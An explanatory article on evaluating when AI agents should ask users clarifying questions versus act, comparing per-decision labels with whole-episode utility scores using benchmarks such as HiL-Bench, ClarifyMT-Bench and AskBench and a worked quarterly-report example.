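# Scoring an agent's clarifying questions: one decision at a time or over the whole trajectory

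## What a score for asking or acting has to measure

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running code, querying databases and writing documents. The model chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. The user usually describes the task in a sentence or two, and the description often leaves something out. The agent can then ask the user, which takes up their time, or act on a likely interpretation, which can ruin the result if it is wrong.

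Researchers have two main ways to score how well an agent chooses between asking and acting. They can compare each choice with a judgment of whether a question was appropriate at that point. Or they can score the final result and subtract a penalty for the burden the agent's questions placed on the user. The same agent can score well by one method and badly by the other.

### What only the user knows

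*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents failed at 33 office tasks in a simulated software company and sorts the information missing from requests into four kinds. The goal may be unclear, as when a user asks for "the summary" without saying who it is for or how long it should be. A constraint may be missing, as when a request for the top customers doesn't say whether to rank them by revenue or number of orders. The agent may not know which input to use, as when a user asks for the "latest" dataset without saying where it is stored. Or the agent may lack context, such as which team "the team" refers to.

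An agent can close some of these gaps alone, for instance by searching the folders for the dataset, but it can't close others. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that make operational plans such as delivery routes and staff rotas. It explains that records may not help because nobody wrote the rule down, conditions changed after someone made the record, or the record is wrong. A dispatcher who asks for today's routes may forget to mention that one driver has to be back by 10:00. If that fact isn't in any file, the agent can learn it only from the dispatcher.

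An agent doesn't need to ask about everything it hasn't been told. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes rules under which a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. A score should therefore measure how well the agent chooses when to ask.

The agent also needs this skill throughout the run, because many gaps appear only once the work has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and run queries, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the means to ask. The request "count the quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent finds that the database contains no threshold for "quick".

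A *decision point* is a moment in a run at which the agent either asks the user something or acts without asking. One completed run of the agent on one task, from the request to the final result, is an *episode*, and the full sequence of its steps is the *trajectory*. (Usage varies: Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a run a trial and its complete record a transcript or trajectory.)

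### Standing in for the user

Few researchers can keep people on hand to answer an agent's questions over thousands of episodes, so most use a *simulated user*, a program, usually a language model, that holds the missing information and replies when the agent asks. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, build theirs from a complete description of the picture the user wants. They break the description into details, remove some, and have a model rewrite the rest as a natural-sounding request. The assistant sees only this request, while the simulated user has the whole description and is instructed to answer what the assistant asks and volunteer nothing more. Trinh and colleagues give their simulated human even less freedom. It compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns either the stored answer or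 a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant.

This arrangement is convenient because the researchers removed the facts themselves, so they know exactly what was missing. But the simulated user's habits affect the agent's score, as *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues, acknowledges about its own measurements. The effect can be large. Tang and colleagues ran the same planning agent with human participants and with an off-the-shelf simulated user. After the agent had submitted a wrong plan, the humans' replies left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the simulated user. An agent that relies on being given that fact will perform better in tests with the simulated user than it does with people.

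### The decision in symbols

Write $\theta$ for the user's intent: everything the user wants from the task, including what the request omits. The agent never sees $\theta$ directly. At decision point $t$ it has only the history $h_t$, which consists of the request and every step, question and answer since. It then either asks, in which case the answer joins the history, or acts. Suppose the episode ends with a result $y$ after $n$ questions. Its final utility is

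$$R = V(y,\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

where $V(y,\theta)$ is the value of the result to a user with that intent and $c_i$ is the cost of question $i$ to the user. The sum of these costs is the *user burden*: time, interruption, waiting.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use nearly this set-up. They give every question the same cost $c$, so the burden is $n$ times $c$. They admit that this is a simplification. Acting means making a final choice, such as which flight to recommend, and ends the conversation. That suits a shopping assistant better than an agent that takes fifty steps before it has a result to deliver. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also model the state of the outside world, such as a room or a code base, which the agent's actions change. Their model lets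 the user correct the agent after it has acted. Both that paper and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole situation.

The agent can't compute $R$ while the episode is running, because $V$ depends on the intent, which it doesn't know. It can only form expectations. For example, Dong and colleagues' agent asks a question when the improvement it expects from that single answer, the question's one-step *value of information*, exceeds the question's cost. The evaluator, who hid the facts, knows $\theta$ and can compute $R$ once the episode is over.

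### Two kinds of score

To produce a *per-turn score*, an evaluator grades each ask-or-act decision separately, usually by comparing it with a reference label of "ask" or "act". Often the evaluator shows an agent or a human annotator a *frozen history*, a fixed record of earlier steps, and has them judge only the next decision. The score shows whether asking was the right move at that moment, given what the agent knew then.

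In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) got such labels without annotators by using BFCL, a widely cited leaderboard for models that call software tools. Some of its dialogues come in two versions, one complete and one with a piece of information removed at a single turn. The model should take the requested action when the information is present and hold back when it is missing. Liu and Han average the two success rates, so a model that always acts and a model that always asks both score 50%. On 223 such pairs, gpt-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the best of seven models.

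BFCL's official score ranked gpt-5.4 sixth on the same dialogues. That score passes a dialogue only if the model's work is correct on every turn except the one where information is missing, which it skips. It also doesn't penalize questions, and BFCL's scripted user never answers them, so the ranking is weak evidence of how gpt-5.4 would do with a user who replies. Liu and Han note that the per-turn figure is limited too, because it doesn't measure whether the model went on to finish the job.

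A *whole-trajectory score*, $R$ in the notation above, is the value of a completed episode's result minus the burden of the questions on the user. An evaluator can use it to judge whether the user benefited overall, but not which of the agent's decisions deserves the credit.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole dialogues. An assistant earns 1 for identifying what the user meant and 0 otherwise. The score then deducts points for the length of the assistant's messages and for faults such as asking again after the matter is settled. GPT 4.1 identified the user's meaning in 79.3% of dialogues and Llama 4 Scout in 79.5%, but their whole-dialogue scores were 0.66 and 0.44. Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as many turns and collected more penalties. A plain success rate would have hidden this gap. The size of the gap depends on the weight that Ta and colleagues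 chose for message length, which is only a rough stand-in for the trouble the assistant causes the user.

### The quarterly report

To compare the two kinds of score, suppose a user tells an agent to write the company's quarterly revenue report. The user doesn't specify whether "quarterly" means the fiscal or the calendar quarter, which cover different months at this company, or whether "revenue" means gross or net. Nothing in the company's files settles either question. As far as the agent can tell, both meanings of each term are equally likely, and knowing the answer to one question wouldn't help it guess the other.

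The report is worth 1 to the user if both choices are right and 0 if either is wrong. The agent can ask about each fact once. The user answers truthfully, the agent follows the answer, and each question subtracts 0.1 unless stated otherwise. If the agent asks nothing, it has to guess both choices, each with a 0.5 chance of being right, so it succeeds with probability 0.25. If it asks one question, it has to guess only one choice and succeeds with probability 0.5. If it asks both, it always succeeds.

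| Questions asked | Chance of a correct report | Cost of questions | Score of a single episode | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 or −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

On average, then, asking both questions is clearly best, but a silent agent can score higher in a single episode. One silent run in four guesses both facts correctly and scores 1, while the agent that asks scores 0.8. Trinh and colleagues criticize ordinary benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as a question; when questions reduce the score, the lucky guess scores higher. A whole-trajectory score is therefore informative about an agent's judgment only as an average over many episodes. A per-turn score with the label "ask" for both facts gives the silent agent zero every time, whether or not its guesses are correct.

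### Later steps, earlier questions, repairable errors

The source of those labels matters because an answer is useful only through what the agent does next. Suppose the agent asks about the quarter, learns that it is the fiscal one, and then guesses the wrong kind of revenue. The report is worth 0, so the question didn't help, although it was sensible. Conversely, M R and colleagues point out that a question with little value of its own can be worth asking because its answer makes a later question useful.

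One remedy is to play out the rest of the run. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does this for 1,036 decision points. It saves the state of the environment at each point, makes a copy for every option open to the agent (such as asking the user, searching or committing to an irreversible step), and lets the agent continue to the end from each copy. It records whether the task succeeded, the interaction cost and whether a critical error occurred. But it runs each option only once. In the report example, an agent that knows the quarter and guesses the kind of revenue is right half of the time, so a single run could make the guess look like a good decision or a bad one.

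The value of a question also depends on what the agent has already asked. In the report, the first answer raises the chance of success by 0.25 and the second raises it by 0.5, whichever fact comes first, so a label can't record a fixed value for the question about revenue. Tang and colleagues found much larger differences in a task about planning shared rides. They computed, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know a particular fact. For the fact that a certain vehicle had to return by 10:00, the loss was 0.353 if the agent knew only the records and 0.007 if it also knew all the other missing facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the loss rose from 0 to 0.141.

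A score also has to measure how much the agent can still correct when it gets an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a request to export data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet. Three models all took this to mean the JSON format, but the user wanted CSV. Models that learned this a tenth of the way through the run produced the right file from the start. At the halfway mark, two of the three had to discard three to five actions and begin again, and at 90% all of them had already finished the job in the wrong format. The *recovered share*, the part of the loss that an answer can still recover, shrank as the same information arrived later in the run.

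Users also repair errors. In the study by Tang and colleagues, where people checked the agent's plans, 32.9% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 7.6% of final plans after rejections and revisions. Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately because even an agent that asked nothing learns from a rejection that something is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking beforehand often brings no benefit when the user can easily correct the answer afterwards. For the quarterly report, the benefit of asking depends largely on when the mistake is found. If the user spots the wrong quarter in a draft, the agent can rerun its query in a minute, but that won't fix a report that has already gone out to investors.

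## Scoring each decision separately

To score decisions one at a time, an evaluator picks some decision points, fixes the history at each, obtains a reference label and compares the agent's choice with that label. In a recorded run of the quarterly report, these points might be when the agent reads the request, when it finds separate columns for gross and net revenue, and just before it sends the report. If the label at one of these points is "ask" and the agent runs a query instead, it scores 0 for that decision.

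Scoring each decision separately takes one call to the model per decision, and nobody has to answer the agent's clarifying questions. Every agent also faces the same situations.

The choice of moments affects the score, however. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) uses recordings of a game in which one player describes a picture and another rebuilds it from clip art. The rebuilding players asked for clarification in about 11% of their messages, but they had asked at half of the 90 moments in the paper's sample. A sample like that inflates the score of an agent that asks too often. Suppose an agent asks at 60% of the moments labelled "ask" and at 20% of the others. On the balanced sample, 75% of its questions match the label, but at the game's natural rate only 27% do.

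### A label for each request

The simplest reference is a label that marks the whole request as ambiguous or clear. The evaluator then measures how often the agent asks about ambiguous requests and how often it asks about clear ones. Suppose a talkative agent asks about 80% of the ambiguous requests and 60% of the clear ones, while a selective agent asks about 70% and 10%. On ambiguous requests alone, the talkative agent scores higher. If the evaluator also counts not asking about a clear request as a success and averages the success rates on the two groups, as Liu and Han did with their paired dialogues, the talkative agent gets 60% and the selective agent 80%.

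*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) measured behavior only on ambiguous requests. A language model wrote 500 user queries, each missing crucial information, and another model scored the replies out of ten. A reply lost four points if its questions missed the most important unknown. The 25 assistants tested averaged 24.2%, and twelve older ones scored below 10%. The newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Newer assistants evidently ask more when information is missing, but a test set without clear requests can't show whether they also ask more when nothing is missing.

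An ambiguous request doesn't always call for a question, either. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their query is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. Labeling a request ambiguous also doesn't specify what the agent should ask or when, which matters more for an agent that works for an hour than for a chatbot that replies once.

### A register of missing facts

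HiL-Bench, the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues with three to five planted gaps per task, replaces the single label with a register of these gaps, called *blockers*. Each entry contains a description of the gap, the exact answer and several ways an agent might ask for it. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, such as a query about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

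A blocker has to make a correct result impossible until the agent resolves it, and its answer mustn't reveal the answer to another blocker. The agent mustn't be able to find or guess the answer either. Trinh and colleagues tested this by running reference models without a way to ask questions, and kept a task only if the models passed it at most 5% of the time. With all the answers supplied, at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time. The quarterly report would fail the first condition, since an agent that never asks gets it right a quarter of the time.

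An agent discovers many blockers only while working, which Trinh and colleagues call *progressive discovery*, so it can't do well by asking a list of questions before it starts. It works through the task in its own way, and the register supplies a reference wherever it stops to ask.

The benchmark's score for asking is Ask-F1. Let $B$ be the set of blockers in a task and $Q$ the set of questions the agent asks. $Q_{\text{rel}}$ contains the questions that the simulated human judges relevant to some blocker, and $B_{\text{addr}}$ contains the blockers that at least one such question resolves. Then

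$$\text{Precision}=\frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Precision}\cdot\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent needs 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

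The formula handles repetition and timing less well. In the quarterly report example, the two missing facts are the blockers, but the agent may now repeat questions and ask about things that don't matter, such as the page layout. The last column gives the average whole-trajectory score after subtracting 0.1 for each question.

| What the agent asks | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Average whole-trajectory score |
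|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarter, once | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| The quarter, three times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Both facts, once each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both facts, once each, after sending the report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Both facts once, and two questions about layout | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Both facts twice, and two questions about layout | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A repeated question about a real blocker counts as relevant every time, so it never lowers precision. If the agent has also asked irrelevant questions, repetition raises its Ask-F1, as the last two rows show, even though the user has more questions to answer. Timing has no effect because the formula ignores order, so an agent that sends the report before asking its questions can still get a perfect Ask-F1.

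The score also depends on how questions are matched to blockers. The simulated human matches each question to at most one blocker, so an agent that asks about the quarter and the kind of revenue in a single sentence gets an answer and credit for only one. Many users would prefer the combined question. The simulated human also missed some relevant questions, recognizing 91% of them in a comparison with human labels. If its errors were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the original would still count against its precision.

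### Asking well and finishing the task

Trinh and colleagues report Ask-F1 alongside a pass rate, the share of tasks that a model completes correctly in at least one of three runs. With all the answers supplied in advance, four models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they did much worse:

| Model | Database: Ask-F1 | Database: pass rate | Software: Ask-F1 | Software: pass rate |
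|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.3% | 5.3% | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 17.3% | 35.6% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 39.3% | 29.9% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although these tasks contain about four blockers each, so it usually could not pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, but only 36% of them were relevant.

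On the database tasks, Ask-F1 and pass rate put the four models in the same order. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. It asked 4.7 questions per task, while the other three asked between 1.5 and 2.7, and only 26% of its questions were relevant. The irrelevant questions lowered its Ask-F1 but not its pass rate, which doesn't factor in the number of questions. Claude passed about 14 of the 150 software tasks and Gemini about 8, so the difference in pass rates is small in absolute terms.

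The agreement on the database tasks no longer holds when more models are included. Among all ten, GPT-5.5 has the highest Ask-F1 on these tasks (59%) but only the sixth-highest pass rate (27%). Across both kinds of task, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar pass rates (21% and 20%) but different Ask-F1 scores (30% and 43%). On the benchmark's web page, Trinh and colleagues explain that GLM-5.1 uses the answers it gets more efficiently to finish tasks.

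Another possible reason is how a model's successes are distributed across tasks. Two agents could ask only relevant questions about tasks with four blockers each. One resolves two blockers in every task, and the other resolves all four in half of the tasks and none in the rest. Both have 100% precision and 50% recall over the whole set, so they have the same Ask-F1. The first agent passes no tasks, while the second can pass up to half.

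Newer models do far better than any of these. In October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the HiL-Bench ranking by Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark, with 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra was third with 65.3. These scores are apparently pass rates over both kinds of task, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 24.3. They don't show how many unnecessary questions the newer models asked.

### Training on the score

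Trinh and colleagues also used the register to train the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn more reward. Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a run and gives little guidance about single questions, so they split it into two parts. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated a question about a resolved blocker. At the end of the run, it earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had discovered. Unlike Ask-F1, the training reward penalizes repetition.

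This reward favors asking on fairly weak suspicion. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 at once and another 0.25 at the end, while a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above $0.1/0.65$, or about 15%. Trinh and colleagues chose the unequal amounts to encourage the model to explore. A user with little time might prefer a higher threshold.

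Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, in separate experiments, and tested on 30 others of each kind. In a blog post about *HiL-Bench*, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on the database tasks and 17 on the software tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model wasn't simply asking more. Its pass rate also rose, although the reward didn't include passing. Training on only one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other.

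Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence of a general skill in recognizing what one can't find out alone. The transfer between such different tasks supports this interpretation, though with 30 test tasks, a single task changes the pass rate by more than three points. Because every task contained blockers, the experiment can't show whether the trained model refrains from asking questions when nothing is missing.

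### When annotators disagree

Recorded runs of real work have no register, so an evaluator usually has to ask people whether they would have asked a clarifying question, and people disagree.

In the clip-art game, Madureira and Schlangen had three annotators read the dialogue up to each of their 90 moments and decide whether to ask for clarification. One annotator asked at 36% of the moments and another at 85%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.10. It fell to 0.02 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth annotator. This was a pilot study with a convenience sample, but agreement was close to chance. Measured against the original players' decisions, the annotators' average F1 score was 0.51, lower than the 0.67 an annotator would have scored by asking every time.

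The players themselves were hardly more consistent. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) examines game instructions that left out a detail the other player needed. After one group of these instructions, players asked a question in 23% of their next turns, and 27% of those questions were about the size of the clip art. After another group, they asked in 49% of their next turns, and 48% of those questions were about its location. The paper concludes that human behavior may be a poor model for learning when to ask. Attempts to learn from it have had limited success. The models in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (2024), which predict when a player will ask, reach an average precision of 0.38 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect.

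If people disagree this much, a label of "ask" or "act" discards most of what they said. An evaluator can keep the disagreement by using the share of annotators who would ask, $q$, as the reference. The agent's side of the comparison is then the probability $p$ that it asks, which the evaluator can estimate by running it several times from the same history. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between $p$ and each annotator's answer, counted as 1 for "ask" and 0 for "act", averaged over the annotators:

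$$\text{Brier}=q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The *log score* replaces the squared difference with a logarithm:

$$\text{Log}=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Lower is better for both, and both are lowest when $p=q$. Suppose seven of ten annotators would ask about the kind of revenue before the agent runs its query, so that $q=0.7$:

| Agent's probability of asking | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
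| 0 | 0.70 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Even the best agent gets 0.21 on the Brier score, because the annotators disagree. The log score penalizes certainty much more heavily. An agent that asks in all ten of its test runs gets an infinite penalty if a single annotator would have acted, so an evaluator who uses the log score has to keep the estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1. The reference is also uncertain, since the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.16 with ten annotators and about 0.29 with three.

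These scores measure how well the agent's behavior matches the spread of opinion among annotators, which isn't quite what a user needs. An agent that asks 70% of the time scores better than one that always asks, but it would serve users like these seven worse because it sometimes skips the question they want. It makes more sense to have the agent state a probability that the user wants a question, score that forecast, and separately judge the decision whether to ask.

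Madureira and Schlangen suggest another way to collect labels. Annotators would see several possible questions and mark the ones they find acceptable at that point. An annotator who wouldn't have asked a question may still find it reasonable, so these labels would separate harmless differences in style from real mistakes.

### Later decisions in a dialogue

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) score a sequence of decisions in dialogues of two or three turns. They start from 1,020 ambiguous queries, each with a clarifying question, and simulate six kinds of user reply: precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong, and a refusal to say more. The kind of reply determines the label for the assistant's next decision, which is to answer after a precise reply or a refusal and to ask again after any of the other four.

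Luo and colleagues conclude that models increasingly answer too early as dialogues get longer. Their published averages for ten models fall from 76.6% correct on the first decision to 54.0% on the second, but the second figure appears to count a dialogue only if both decisions were right. Each model's second score is within a point of its accuracy on the first decision multiplied by its accuracy on the second alone, which they report elsewhere in the paper. On average, the second decisions alone were right 70.5% of the time, which is a much smaller decline. The third-turn average, 49.2%, isn't comparable with the averages for the first two decisions because it covers only the four kinds of reply after which the assistant should ask again.

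The models also often kept asking questions after the user had refused to say more. They correctly stopped only 44% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 14.5% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B was right after 96.6% of precise replies but only 36.5% of vague ones, because it tends to answer regardless of what the user says. An assistant that always asked a second question would be right after four of the six kinds of reply, or 66.7% of the time, a higher score than two of the ten models got.

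The labels also miss details that should affect the decision. Suppose the agent asks which quarter the user means and the user says "the fiscal one". Because this reply is precise, the benchmark's rule is that the agent should now write the report, although it still doesn't know whether to use gross or net revenue. Luo and colleagues describe a better rule, which is to stop asking once every required detail is known and none of them conflict. They didn't use it because working out the required details for every open-ended query would have cost too much.

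### Histories the agent would never produce

ClarifyMT-Bench tests each model on dialogues that others wrote. Llama 3.1 8B asked a question after only 53% of the opening queries and answered the rest immediately. The benchmark still tests its second decision in every dialogue, so nearly half of those tests put the model in a conversation it would already have ended.

The problem is general. Let $s(h)$ be the probability that an agent's choice matches the label after history $h$. A test on frozen histories measures

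$$S_{\text{frozen}}=\sum_h D(h)\,s(h)$$

where $D(h)$ is the share of the test set with that history. The agent's users experience

$$S_{\text{own}}=\sum_h d(h)\,s(h)$$

where $d(h)$ is how often the agent reaches that history when it works by itself. The two can differ greatly, even if every label is correct.

Suppose the test set for the quarterly report has equal numbers of two kinds of frozen history. One contains only the request. In the other, the agent is halfway through the work and hasn't asked anything. The label is "ask" in both. An early asker always asks at the start, but carries on if it is placed halfway through a run without having asked. A late asker starts work at once and asks halfway. Both score 50% on the frozen test. In its own runs, the early asker never reaches the halfway point without having asked, so it makes the right choice every time. The late asker wrongly starts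 work without asking in every run, then makes the right choice halfway through.

The annotators are in a similar position. They read a conversation they took no part in, and Madureira and Schlangen cite experiments in which such "overhearers" understood less than the people who were talking. This may partly explain why their annotators agreed even less with the original players than with each other.

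An evaluator can avoid the problem by taking the histories from the agent's own runs, as HiL-Bench does. This adds little work when the evaluator uses a register, because the same list of facts applies whatever the agent does, but it is expensive with annotators, who have to label new histories for every new agent.

### Ten people who each want one question

Majority labels for single steps can also combine into a run that no annotator wants. Suppose ten annotators read a run of the quarterly report in which the agent asks nothing, and each wants it to ask exactly one question. Four would ask at step 1, three at step 4 and three at step 8. The vote is six to four against asking at step 1, and seven to three against at steps 4 and 8. A silent agent agrees with the majority at every step and scores 100%, although all ten annotators want a question.

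Using the shares instead of the majorities only partly helps. An agent that asks with probability 0.4 at step 1 and 0.3 at steps 4 and 8, independently, gets the best possible Brier score at every step. It averages one question per run, as the annotators wished, but it asks none in $0.6\times0.7\times0.7=29\%$ of its runs and two or three in another 26%.

What went wrong is that each annotator marked a favorite moment, while the agent has to decide what to do given what has already happened. If the evaluator asks "Should the agent ask now?" and shows a history without any question, the people who would have asked earlier will probably still want one. If the history contains the question and its answer, they won't want it again:

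| Step | Would choose this step for the question | Want a question now, if nobody has asked | Want a question now, if the agent has asked and the user has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | – |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With the same wishes, most of the ten people now vote for asking at step 4 if the agent has been silent, but all ten vote against it if the agent asked at step 1. The label for a step therefore depends on what the agent did before it. If an evaluator collects labels on a silent run and applies them to an agent that asked at step 1, the agent will lose points at steps 4 and 8 for not repeating a question the user has already answered.

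## Scoring the completed episode by its result

An evaluator can do without labels for single steps by letting the agent finish the task, with a simulated user to answer its questions, and checking the result. If $R_j$ is the final utility of episode $j$, the agent's score after $N$ episodes is the average

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j$$

When the result is scored, it no longer matters that the ten annotators each wanted one question but at different steps. An agent that asks at step 1 and one that asks at step 8 get the same score if the answer helps them equally. If the later agent has already built the report on the wrong quarter and can't go back, it scores lower without anyone having to label step 8.

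### From exam question to conversation

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, apply this procedure to questions with known answers. Their benchmark, AskBench, draws on four existing test sets in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. For each question, a language model removes some details or makes them vague, then lists what is missing. One question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis based on his ECG. The version given to the assistant mentions only a patient with chest pain. The missing points include his age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the ECG pattern.

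Another model, the judge, runs the conversation. After each message from the assistant, it decides whether the assistant has asked a question or given a final answer. It replies to questions as the user, revealing only what the assistant asked for, and checks the final answer against the known one. The assistant has three turns and must answer on the last, so it can ask at most twice, although one message can cover several points.

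AskBench has 400 questions with missing details. Another 400 keep the details but add false claims that the assistant should correct. Zhao and colleagues also trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, one on each kind of question. On the questions with missing details, the results were:

| Model | Correct final answer | Had every missing point before answering | Asked again when nothing was missing |
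|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly but had all the missing details only 12.4% of the time. At least 44% of its answers were therefore correct without all the details. The details mattered overall, since Gemini averaged about 93% on complete questions from the same four sources. But some questions are multiple-choice, so a guess can be right, and Zhao and colleagues checked 50 items and found some where the removed details weren't decisive.

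The training reward combined both ways of scoring. The model earned 0.8 for a question aimed at some of the missing points and 1 for a question that covered them all. It lost 0.8 for a question aimed at none and 2 for answering before the last turn. It also earned 1 for a correct final answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy nearly doubled, but not all of the gain comes from asking, because the model's average on complete questions also rose, from about 56% to 74%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy consistently rises with the share of conversations in which the model obtains every missing point, but their two trained versions have the same accuracy despite differing by 13 percentage points on that share.

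The final result is easier to grade than the questions. When three judge models re-scored 50 conversations, any two of them agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% to 98% of cases, but agreed on what the earlier turns had covered in only 60% to 80%.

A score based on the result can still depend more on the rules of the conversation than on whether the answer is right. In a stricter version of AskBench, the assistant has two turns and may use the first only to clarify. On the questions with false claims, Gemini's accuracy fell from 84% to 1% because it answered immediately in 387 of 400 conversations. The rules count an immediate answer as a failure, so the 1% doesn't show how many of those answers were right.

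### Consequences of earlier choices

In AskBench, all the gaps are in the first message. When gaps turn up during the work, how the agent handles one affects what it faces next. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent answers by searching the web. Each question is a chain of steps, one to three of which are ambiguous. If the agent asks a well-aimed clarifying question at an ambiguous step, the simulated user gives it a clue.

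One question begins with an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games. The user means *My Time at Sandrock*, but *My Time at Portia* also won an award. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a real company at the next step, which asks for the publisher. It then researches the wrong company, and nothing in the search results reveals the error. A test on frozen histories would correct the history before the agent's next decision. Here the mistake carries over into the later steps, as it would for a user.

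Claude Opus 4.7 passed 57.0% of the steps in DiscoBench but answered only 39.8% of the questions correctly. When Tao and colleagues added a reminder that requests might be ambiguous, the model's F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 48.9% to 68.9%, but its share of correct answers fell to 38.9%. An evaluator who scored only the decisions to ask would have reported a large improvement.

*ToolTurns* extends the episode past the first answer. Each of its 2,620 dialogues contains an incomplete request and two follow-up requests that the simulated user bases on the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, fulfilled 69.6% of the requests but fulfilled all three in only 39.8% of the dialogues. If success on each request were independent, it would have fulfilled all three in 34% of the dialogues, so successes tend to cluster in the same dialogues.

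The benchmark also has a judge grade each dialogue on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. These quality grades are a poor substitute for checking whether the agent did what the user asked. The nine models' rankings by quality and by success have a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality and eighth on success. It made the fewest calls to outside tools, which helped its efficiency grade whether or not the user got an answer.

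### Lucky guesses

In its lucky runs, the silent agent outscores the agent that asks both questions about the quarterly report. Those runs make silence look wise only to an evaluator who judges a decision by what happened afterwards, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. The alternative is to judge it by what the agent knew at the time, which means comparing the expected utility of each option given the history:

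$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,\text{ask}]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,\text{act}]$$

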